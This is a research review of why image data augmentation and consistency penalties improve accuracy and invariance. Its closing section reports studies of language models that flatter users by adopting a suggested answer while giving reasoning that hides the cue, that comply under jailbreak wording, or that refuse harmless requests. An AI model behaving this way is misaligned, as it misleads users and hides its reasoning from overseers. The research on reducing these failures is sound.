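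The researchers compared augmentations in pairs. In 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the more accurate augmentation had higher affinity, higher diversity or both. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two properties unrelated to accuracy or to each other would meet this condition in 75% of pairs. If the augmentation with higher diversity always had lower affinity, every pair would meet it. Strong distortions do tend to lower affinity and raise the training loss, so the figures should be compared with the rate that this trade-off would produce by itself.

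Marcu and Prügel-Bennett found a pair that fails the test. They used the definitions from an earlier version of the study, *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020). There, affinity is the difference between the two accuracies, and diversity is the training loss itself. For a given network, the old and new definitions rank augmentations in the same order.

| CIFAR-10 | Affinity (points) | Diversity |
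|---|---|---|
| MixUp | −12.6 | 0.41 |
| FMix | −25.6 | 0.34 |

FMix is lower on both measures, so it should be the worse augmentation, but it generalised better in tests. This one pair doesn't refute the rule, since about one CIFAR-10 pair in 110 breaks it anyway. But it does show a weakness in affinity, which is measured with a network that has never seen a mask. The interference index showed that such a network may mistake the edges of a mask for part of a truck. That confusion lowers FMix's affinity, even though training on FMix images may remove the confusion.

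### Blending in images from another dataset

MixUp's inventors attributed its success to making the model behave linearly between training examples. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested this by taking the second image of each pair from a different dataset and ignoring its label. For example, they might blend a CIFAR-10 cat with a CIFAR-100 orchid and keep "cat" as the target.

The experiment used the version of MixUp in which each image keeps its own label and moves part of the way towards a random partner. Within one dataset, this is equivalent to ordinary MixUp, because the same blends also occur with the partner's label. But no training image here has the label "orchid", so the best output for a blend of the cat and the orchid is "cat" with full confidence. The experiment therefore trains the model for invariance to an overlay instead of linearity. This invariance is demanding, because with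 $\alpha = 1$ the labelled image is the fainter of the two in a quarter of the blends.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. "The other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 task and the reverse.

| Second image from | CIFAR-10: MixUp | FMix | CutMix | CIFAR-100: MixUp | FMix | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
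| The other CIFAR | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 66.4 | 74.5 | 74.1 |

On CIFAR-10, MixUp gives slightly higher accuracy when it mixes in images from CIFAR-100 instead of other CIFAR-10 images. A network therefore doesn't need to learn to interpolate linearly between labels to reach this accuracy. The result is also hard to explain by how much the augmentation shifts the data distribution. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett argue that the two CIFAR experiments distort the training images by a similar amount, yet one raises accuracy and the other lowers it by 2.3 points. They suggest that the effect depends on which features the added image disturbs, though they say that a single experiment can't support general conclusions.

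The experiment doesn't show whether linearity contributes to the benefit of ordinary MixUp. The comparison doesn't include training without mixing, and its MixUp networks are not very accurate. In the original MixUp paper, a ResNet-18 trained without mixing was about as accurate as these MixUp networks. All the CIFAR-10 figures above may therefore lack most of MixUp's usual benefit, in which case they can't show what causes it.

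Earlier findings differ on how much MixUp's labels need to match the blend of images. In the original paper, MixUp lost most of its gain when the labels did not follow the proportions of the blend. Harris and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which performance changed only mildly when the labels were mixed at random, independently of the images.

### How many photographs an augmentation is worth

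Another approach is to ask how much real data would have the same effect. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10 with the same ten classes, using up to about 193,500 images. Accuracy followed a curve of the form $f(n) = an^{-c} + b$ for $n$ training images. With one curve for ordinary training and one for an augmentation, the number of extra images that the augmentation is worth is

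$$f_{\text{ordinary}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{augmented}}(n)\big) - n.$$

Mirroring made 48,000 images as useful as about 90,000 unaugmented ones, a multiple of 1.88. The next table gives this multiple for several augmentations, on new CINIC-10 images and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Augmentation | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| Upside-down flips | 1.25 | 0.11 |
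| Crops | 2.59 | 0.67 |
| Mirroring and crops | 3.79 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | No number of images is enough |
| TrivialAugment | 2.12 | No number of images is enough |

Upside-down cars and horses are almost as rare as blended ones, but flipping images upside down improves accuracy on the ordinary test as much as adding a quarter more data would. It does a lot of harm on corrupted images, though. Mirroring with crops helps on ordinary images as much as nearly quadrupling the dataset, but hurts on corrupted ones as much as discarding three quarters of it. These comparisons exaggerate differences in corruption robustness, because accuracy on corrupted images hardly improves with more clean data, so a small change in accuracy corresponds to a large change in the number of images. The claim that no number of images is enough also depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond the data. Even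 so, an augmentation's value for clean accuracy is clearly a poor guide to its value for robustness.

The number of extra real images an augmentation is worth also depends on the size of the dataset. With 50,000 original images, TrivialAugment combined with mirroring and crops was worth about 100,000 extra images, but its advantage faded quickly as real images were added. Mirroring was worth less at first but kept its value for longer. This fits the distribution account, since a distorted image is a useful substitute only while real ones are scarce.

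### Invariance, variety and noise

Geiping and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of mirroring comes from invariance. They built three kinds of network that are exactly invariant to mirroring, for example by averaging the predictions for a picture and its mirror image, and trained them without augmentation. On small and medium datasets, an ordinary network trained with random mirroring was more accurate than all three. The invariant networks caught up as the data grew. So when data is limited, augmentation has a benefit beyond invariance, even for mirroring, where the invariance is clearly correct.

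A further experiment used one CIFAR-10 image from each class. Every training and test image was a rotated copy of one of these ten, and the model had to recognise which one. Adding mirrored copies and crops to the training set helped, and crops helped a great deal, even though no rotation can produce a mirrored or shifted copy. The crops may still resemble the test images, because small parts of the picture move in much the same way when it is shifted as when it is rotated. Turning a 32-pixel-wide image by 10 degrees moves a point near the edge by about 2.6 pixels, and the crops shifted the content by up to four pixels.

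The extra benefit could come from variety or from randomness. Both studies found that altering each image once and training only on the altered version brings no real gain, so an augmentation has to add images rather than just replace them. In *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, turning every training image upside down lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training gave higher final accuracy than ordinary training. The upside-down images were therefore useful early on, even though the network had to unlearn part of what it learned from them.

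Random alterations also make the parameter updates noisier, and many researchers associate noisy training with flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Flat minima in turn tend to go with better accuracy on new images. Geiping and colleagues measured the noise in the gradients at the end of training, and the distance that they could move the parameters in a random direction before the loss on unaltered images reached 1. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

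| Training images | Gradient noise | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Mirroring and crops, four fixed copies | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Mirroring and crops, new each time | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| The same with TrivialAugment, four fixed copies | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| The same with TrivialAugment, new each time | 31.3 | 20.1 |

Training on new augmented copies at every step gives noisier gradients and flatter minima than reusing fixed copies, but flatness can't explain all of the benefit. Four fixed copies of each image, made by mirroring and cropping, led to a slightly sharper minimum than no augmentation. On CINIC-10, four such copies still made each image worth 2.94 unaugmented images, compared with 3.79 for new copies. If this result can be combined with the sharpness result, which came from a different dataset, about 70% of the extra value came without any gain in flatness. Randomness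 accounts for at most the remaining 30%, because new copies also add variety.

All of these experiments used augmentations that alter one image and keep its label, so they don't test MixUp. But they show that resemblance and invariance don't fully explain even the conventional methods.

### Evening out strong and weak features

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, explain in linear models how unrealistic images can help. With squared error, a linear model $\theta \cdot x$ and an alteration that leaves the average image unchanged, the variance term in the augmented loss is

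$$\theta^{\top}\,\operatorname{Cov}_g(gx)\,\theta.$$

The augmentation acts as a penalty on the weights, and its covariance determines which weights it penalises. The altered images do not have to look real for this penalty to apply.

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features, a strong one with variance 100 and a weak one with variance 1. Adding random noise of variance 1 to both penalises their weights equally. This shrinks the best weights to 99% and 50% of their values without noise, so the model relies much less on the weak feature. Suppose instead that we delete each feature with a probability of 20% and scale up the rest to keep the average the same. Deleting the strong feature changes the prediction more, so its weight gets a proportionally larger penalty, and both weights shrink to 80%. Lin and colleagues show that masking and Cutout tend to even out the data in this way. Zhang,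 Deng and colleagues derived a penalty of similar form, $\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta$, for MixUp in models such as logistic regression.

Whether this helps depends on the task. Shrinking every weight to 80% makes a predicted house price wrong but doesn't change the sign of a classifier's score. Lin and colleagues find that popular augmentations often add harmful bias to regression when the model has more parameters than examples, while in classification the bias often doesn't change the answer. This would explain why distorted images work well for recognising objects, but the explanation may not carry over from linear models, whose features are fixed, to deep networks, which learn their own.

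### Changing which features the network learns

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies how augmentation changes which features a network learns. In its example, a network that should detect cows learns the texture of grass instead and memorises the few cows in deserts. Blurring the training images removes much of the grass texture, which makes the cow easier to learn by comparison. The blurred images don't need to resemble anything the network will later be used on.

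Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network, in a model much like the one that Oh and Yun later used for Cutout and CutMix. Each image contains one useful feature and a patch of strong noise. The network learns a feature in a time proportional to $1/\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is the share of the $n$ training images that contain it. It memorises an image's noise in a time proportional to $n/\sigma^q$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $q$ is a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network. Apart from constants, the network learns the feature first if

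$$n\rho_k > \sigma^q.$$

The left side is the number of images with the feature. If there are 10,000 images and $\sigma^q$ is 500, the network learns a feature that occurs in 5,000 images but not one that occurs in 100. As in Oh and Yun's model, it memorises the images with the rare feature and can only guess on new images that have it. The augmentation in the proof turns every feature into every other one, as mirroring turns a cow facing right into a cow facing left. Each feature then occurs in 10,000 images, and the network learns them all.

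This account also predicts limited invariance. A network trained on mirrored cows learns to recognise cows facing either way, but it need not give the same output for other pictures and their mirror images. Azulay and Weiss found that invariance is weaker on atypical pictures, which fits this prediction.

In one experiment, Shen and colleagues planted a false clue in CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs by adding a row of random pixels to the upper half of some cat pictures and the lower half of some dog pictures. Their augmentation moved only this row, by up to two pixels. Accuracy on test pictures without the row improved, even when the rows for cats and dogs stayed far enough apart that the clue still revealed the class. The augmentation made the false clue harder to learn without adding any new views of cats or dogs.

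A second experiment suggests that augmentation does more than add data. Shen and colleagues used artificial images in which the useful feature could appear in different places, and added extra examples with the feature in one particular place. Unless the noise was very strong, the larger training set gave no higher accuracy than the smaller, balanced one.

Neither the proof nor these experiments cover MixUp. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) extends the feature account to MixUp by treating a blend as an image that contains some features of another class. In the paper's simplified model, a network trained with MixUp learns each class's features strictly better, by the paper's measure, than one trained without it. Test accuracy on ordinary images is the same, so the predicted benefit is in robustness, for example to noisy data. The model therefore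 doesn't explain why MixUp improves clean accuracy on real photographs.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The accounts overlap, since an augmentation that evens out features may also make training noisier and have lower affinity. But their predictions differ in a few cases.

If linearity matters, a network trained on blends of images from its own dataset should do better than one trained on blends with images from another dataset. Its advantage should grow the more closely its outputs on blended images follow a straight line between the two labels. Repeating the cross-dataset experiment with stronger networks and a baseline trained without MixUp would test this. If randomness matters most, training on a fixed set of blends should lose most of MixUp's benefit, and adding as much noise as MixUp does to the gradients in ordinary training should recover it.

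If the distribution account is right, affinity and diversity, measured for a new set of mixing methods, should rank them correctly more often than the trade-off between the two would alone. If the feature account is right, the gains should come mostly from images with rare features and depend on what the second image contains. The opposite results for the two CIFAR datasets are some evidence for the feature account. A more direct test would be to plant a rare but useful feature in the training images, as Shen and colleagues did with a false one, and check whether networks trained with MixUp learn it more often.

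In Yang and colleagues' 2026 results on corruptions, MixUp helped even more on the dissimilar set than on the standard one. This favours the feature account over imitation because it would fit networks that have learned more features, although the results don't show whether these networks did.

Blending and masking may also work for different reasons. Harris and colleagues take their autoencoder results to mean that MixUp stops a network from learning details specific to individual images, while masking makes memorisation harder without distorting what the network learns. When they trained on fewer CIFAR-10 images, alternating between batches of MixUp and FMix, a masking method, could beat either method alone, which suggests that the two work differently.

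## Training for invariance directly

Rotations, shifts and changes of colour are usually meant to make a model's output invariant to those changes, though it is unclear whether MixUp needs any invariance to work. Training on the augmented data encourages invariance only indirectly, but engineers can add a term to the loss that measures how much the output changes when the input is transformed.

### The consistency penalty

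For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a transformation $g$, the loss becomes

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\, d\big(f(x), f(gx)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between two outputs and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The distance can be the squared difference between the raw class scores, for example, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities. AugMix's consistency term is a penalty of this kind, and Hernández-García and colleagues applied one to the layers inside a network.

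The penalty still has an effect when both copies are classified correctly and the ordinary loss is near zero. Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs gives "cat" a raw score of 8 on an upright cat and 4 on a copy rotated by 20 degrees. The probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.982, so the average cross-entropy is only 0.009, but the squared difference between the scores is 16. The penalty therefore pulls the scores together much more strongly than cross-entropy pushes them up. This can prevent errors on other images, since a score that drops this much over 20 degrees may fall below zero at 30 degrees, or at 20 degrees on a less typical cat.

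The penalty doesn't use labels, so it also works on unlabelled images. It can't replace the task loss, because a model that gives every image the same output has a penalty of zero. Training computes the penalty only on training images, so premise 3, that constancy carries over to new images, still has to hold.

### Penalties on rotated and shifted images

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* gives a theoretical reason to expect little harm from such penalties. It groups images into sets of transformed copies and scores each set by the highest loss among its copies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every solution that minimises this worst-case loss is invariant within each set. If all copies in a set have the same correct label, the solution also has the lowest possible clean loss. The proof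 assumes that the sets don't overlap, but the sets formed by rotating every image by up to 30 degrees do, so it offers no guarantee for the experiments.

Those experiments used a ResNet-32, with the same range of rotations and shifts and the same grid of 775 settings as Engstrom and colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

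| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| The same with penalty | 89.47 | 73.22 | 96.23 | 90.92 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Worst of 10 with penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to training with random rotations and shifts raises grid accuracy by 15 points. The result is slightly better than worst-of-10 training without a penalty, and it takes much less computation. The network doesn't need labels for the rotated copies. When the task loss covered only the unrotated images and the copies were used only in the penalty, grid accuracy was 73.50%.

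Combining the penalty with worst-of-10 training removes 22% of the remaining grid errors on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on SVHN. The theory predicts no trade-off on SVHN because house numbers already appear at many angles in photographs. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy is still 13 points below clean accuracy, so the penalised network is far from invariant over the whole range.

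The figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of the penalties, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by grid accuracy on the test images. However, the penalised networks beat the others over a wide range of $\lambda$ values.

### Building the invariance in

A network's design can also rule out different outputs altogether. The simplest such design averages an ordinary network over every transformation in a group. For quarter turns, with $r$ standing for a turn of 90 degrees,

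$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[f(x) + f(rx) + f(r^2x) + f(r^3x)\big].$$

Replacing $x$ with $rx$ only reorders the four terms, since four quarter turns restore the original image. Rotating any image by a quarter turn therefore leaves the output unchanged, whether or not the image was in the training data, and even before any training. Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022) prove this for groups in general in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*. The method requires one evaluation of the network for each transformation.

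Group convolutions transform the filters instead of the picture. Each layer applies all rotated versions of every filter, so rotating the picture rearranges the layer's responses in a predictable way, a property called equivariance. Pooling the responses across the rotated versions at the end makes the network's output invariant to rotation.

The guarantee covers only the transformations the designer chose. The regularisation paper tested G-ResNet, a network with quarter turns, mirroring and shifts built in, on the same grid of small rotations and shifts. With standard training, its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.85%, not much better than the ordinary network's 9.52%. Random rotations during training raised it to 71.64%, slightly below the ordinary network with the penalty. On SVHN, the penalised ordinary network reached 90.92%, compared with 84.9% for G-ResNet with random rotations and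 84.21% and 79.28% for two other specialised designs.

The paper concludes that penalties match or outperform purpose-built architectures. That is true of these networks, but an architecture designed for quarter turns has no special advantage at 20 degrees. The paper leaves combining the two approaches for future work, and the combination might do better than either alone.

Group convolutions need more computation as rotations get finer. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) notes that these convolutions are feasible only for small, discrete sets of transformations or with coarse sampling. On a pixel grid, interpolation also disturbs rotations and subsampling disturbs shifts. Many disturbances, such as fog, have no group structure to build into a network.

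Augmentation can help even when the architecture has built-in equivariance. Benton and colleagues predicted an energy level of small molecules, which does not depend on a molecule's position or orientation. Random rotations and shifts cut an ordinary network's error from 52.7 to 36.5 thousandths of an electronvolt. A network with built-in equivariance to shifts had an error of 34.2 without augmentation and 30.2 with it.

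### Equal losses instead of equal outputs

Some methods compare the losses on an image and its copy, not the outputs. Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ell(f(x),y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell(f(gx),y) + \lambda\Big(\sqrt{\ell(f(x),y)} - \sqrt{\ell(f(gx),y)}\Big)^2.$$

Penalizing the difference in loss between an image and its augmented copy is a weaker requirement than invariance, because cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. If a network gives a cat picture 0.4 cat and 0.6 dog, and its copy 0.4 cat and 0.6 truck, the penalty is zero even though the answer has changed from dog to truck.

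The penalty can still work where plain augmentation fails. In one experiment, networks sorted coloured digits into two groups. The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time. Its colour, red or green, matched the label for 80% of training images but only 10% of test images. The augmentation recoloured each digit at random, which should have made the network ignore colour. Yet test accuracy was 29.61% with augmentation and 32.70% without it. With the penalty, it was 73.10%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone.

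Plain augmentation probably failed because half of the loss still came from the original images, where colour was a better clue than shape. A network can rely on colour when a digit is red or green and on shape when it has any other colour. Such a network has a low augmented loss without being invariant, so premise 2 fails. The penalty discourages this solution because the network would have different losses on the two copies.

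This pressure can be strong enough to push up the loss on the original. Suppose the loss is 0.04 on the original and 0.16 on the copy, with $\lambda = 1$. The gradient then weights the copy's loss by 1 and the original's by −0.5, so the update lowers the loss on the recoloured digit and raises it on the original, which removes an advantage that depended on colour.

Huang and colleagues also ran two experiments with rotated digits. In the first, they trained networks on upright digits, plus augmented copies rotated to any angle, and tested them on digits rotated by 90 degrees. The penalty made almost no difference to accuracy (95.95% against 95.82%). In the second, they trained on digits rotated by 90 and 270 degrees, plus augmented copies from two ranges of angles that excluded the test angles of 0 and 180 degrees. The penalty raised accuracy from 71.05% to 84.08%. The penalty helped much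 more when the augmentation was incomplete, although the experiments also differed in their training and test angles.

The choice of $\lambda$ mattered a lot. In another version of the colour experiment, validation accuracy rose from 47.87% at $\lambda = 1$ to 72.73% at $\lambda = 1000$. The validation images appear to have had the test set's reversed colours, so an engineer who can't foresee such a reversal could not tune the penalty this way.

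Hounie and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a limit. They minimise the ordinary loss subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(f(gx), y)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

and draw transformations more often the higher the loss they cause. To do so, the program proposes a random transformation and compares its loss with that of the current one. If the current loss is 0.5 and the proposed one 0.2, it switches with a probability of 40%. It always switches to a higher loss.

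The engineer chooses an acceptable loss $\varepsilon$ for the altered images. During training, the program adjusts a multiplier $\gamma$, which sets how much those images count, to achieve that loss. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ rises when the loss on the altered images is 1.0 and falls when it is 0.6. If $\gamma$ reaches zero, augmentation stops affecting the updates.

With a broad set of transformations, this raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 79.86% under TrivialAugment to 81.19% for a small network, and from 84.33% to 84.89% for a larger one. On SVHN it lowered accuracy slightly, from 98.11% to 98.01%. These are clean accuracies, so they don't measure invariance. The constraint only limits the loss on altered images, and outputs can vary within that limit.

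### Learning how far to rotate

All of these methods need someone to choose the transformations and their range. Augerino, the method of Benton and colleagues, learns the range during training. It writes the rotation angle as $\phi = \theta u$, with $u$ drawn evenly between −1 and 1, so that the loss has a gradient with respect to the limit $\theta$ as well as the network's parameters. Training minimises

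$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\ell(f(R_{\theta u}\,x), y)\big] - \lambda\theta^2,$$

where $R_\phi$ rotates the picture by $\phi$. The second term rewards wide ranges. At test time the program averages the network's outputs over several rotations from the learned range.

The reward is necessary because the training loss stays flat until the rotations start to create wrong labels, as in the experiment with video-game characters. Even a small reward widens the range up to that point. On digits that appear at every angle, Augerino learned to rotate through the full circle and reached 98.9% accuracy. When the task was to predict how far a photograph of a face had been turned, the range correctly shrank to almost nothing.

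Rommel and colleagues found that in their extension of the method, the learned range shrinks to zero without the reward, which matches what Benton and colleagues had described. They also point out that Augerino's geometric transformations, which include shifts, rotations, scaling and shears, leave out mirroring, one of the most useful augmentations for photographs.

Results on CIFAR-10 conflict about whether Augerino beats fixed augmentations. Benton and colleagues reported 93.81% accuracy with Augerino and 92.64% with a fixed set of common augmentations. Rommel and colleagues, using a different network, got 91.6% with Augerino and 93.6% with ordinary flips and crops. Part of the difference may come from how many copies of each image were used per training step. Benton and colleagues used four for their best result and got only 92.22% with one, the number Rommel and colleagues used. Where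 good augmentations are already known, learning their range brings at most a small gain.

Averaging over a limited range also loses the guarantee of invariance that averaging over a full group provides. Suppose the program averages over turns of up to 90 degrees either way. The average covers angles from −90 to 90 for an upright picture, and from 0 to 180 for the same picture turned by 90 degrees. The ranges only half overlap, so the two averages can differ. Benton and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the network itself having learned to give similar answers within the range.

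Averaging does help small networks, which may be unable to learn an invariance from augmentation alone. Rommel and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to classify noisy waves by frequency, then measured their invariance to small frequency shifts using a metric from Bouchacourt and colleagues. Even when trained with exactly the right augmentation, the smallest networks were less invariant than the larger ones. Networks that also averaged their outputs over learned shifts were almost perfectly invariant at every size.

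### When augmentation is the wrong way to use a known invariance

Even if the invariance is certain, augmentation may not make the best use of it. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) examines how many training examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate with high probability. In the standard theory, this number grows with the VC dimension of the available models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

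Rotating 1,000 upright images in steps of 10 degrees gives 36,000 versions. A flexible family of models can label these versions in any way, so its VC dimension on them is 36,000. If a learner trains on every rotation of each example, only one version of each image counts, so the relevant number is 1,000. Augmentation therefore lowers the theoretical sample requirement by a factor of 36, apart from logarithmic terms.

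This assumes that at least one available model labels all the transformed images correctly. Shao and colleagues prove that even then, augmentation is not always optimal, because it uses the invariance of the training examples but not of the test examples. The family of models in their proof can be illustrated with the whole numbers from 1 to 200 and their negatives. Changing a number's sign never changes its correct label. Every available model labels exactly 100 positive numbers 1 and everything else 0.

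A learner that applies the symmetry to a test input needs no training data here. All models label −7 as 0, so if 7 occurs in the data, its label must be 0 too. With augmentation, however, the learner has to pick one of the available models, and that model labels 100 positive numbers as 1, so it misclassifies any of them that appear in the test. The optimal method checks which answers are consistent across all transformed copies of the test input. Shao and colleagues see this as some theoretical support for adapting models at test time.

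Augmentation can do harm when no available model is right on all the transformed images. In one example, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, and the augmentation swaps the backgrounds. The only available models look at the background and ignore the bird. Without augmentation, a single labelled picture is enough to learn which background goes with which bird, so the error is zero. With augmentation, each background appears equally often with both labels, so the learner can only guess on new pictures.

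The example is less discouraging than it sounds for an engineer who wants a robust model, because a deep network can also use the bird itself, and a model that relies on the background would fail on a duck in a field. The result shows that a model must be able to represent the invariant solution before augmentation can teach it. It also implies that an optimal learner here must distinguish original images from altered ones. Hounie and colleagues' method makes this distinction, although Shao and colleagues' proofs don't cover that method.

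### Irrelevant cues in prompts

Language models also change their answers for reasons that should not matter. If a user writes that the answer is probably B, a model may choose B and produce reasoning that supports it, without mentioning the user's suggestion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, treat this as a failure of invariance, with the suggestion as the transformation. Their training works in three steps:

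1. Give the model a multiple-choice question without any suggestion, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a suggestion in favour of a randomly chosen answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response to the altered question.

The recorded response replaces the distance in a consistency penalty, and nobody has to supply correct answers. Because the choice in step 2 is random, the suggestion is sometimes right, so the model learns to ignore it rather than do the opposite.

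Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 10,000 such pairs, half of them without written reasoning, and on 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. They trained a control model on its own responses to unaltered questions. They then tested the models on new kinds of question with nine cues. Training had included only one of these cues, the suggested answer. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the wrong answer the cue pointed to than it would have without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

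| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square next to an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Misleading outcome of a bet | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer already in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
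| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Training reduces the effect of the trained cue by 86%. It reduces the effect of the eight untrained cues by an average of 37%, compared with 12% for the control. The invariance extends beyond the training cue, but unevenly. The order of the options still affects the model almost as much as before, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore. They suspect that wrong arguments still mislead the model because it copies faulty steps from them.

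Variety in training helped here, as it did with image corruptions. Chua and colleagues had used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. With a single wording, the average reduction on untrained cues was only 20%.

If a model misunderstands a question without the cue, the training teaches it to repeat the mistake when the cue is present. Premise 1 is also less secure here than for small rotations, because a user's argument may be good evidence. A model that learned to ignore all arguments would be too invariant.

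*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the idea to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) and to jailbreaks (prompts whose wording leads a model to comply with requests it should refuse). It compares Chua and colleagues' method, which makes the model's outputs consistent, with one that makes its internal activations consistent. The choice resembles the one between penalising changes in an image classifier's final answer and penalising changes in its layers' activations.

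The researchers had expected more from training the activations, but training the outputs defended better against jailbreaks. Activation training, however, barely affected how often the model refused harmless requests. Such refusals are a risk of consistency training, because a model that learns to ignore the wording around a harmful request may also ignore wording that makes a request harmless. The researchers also note that the target responses come from the model itself, so they don't go out of date when developers move to a newer model.
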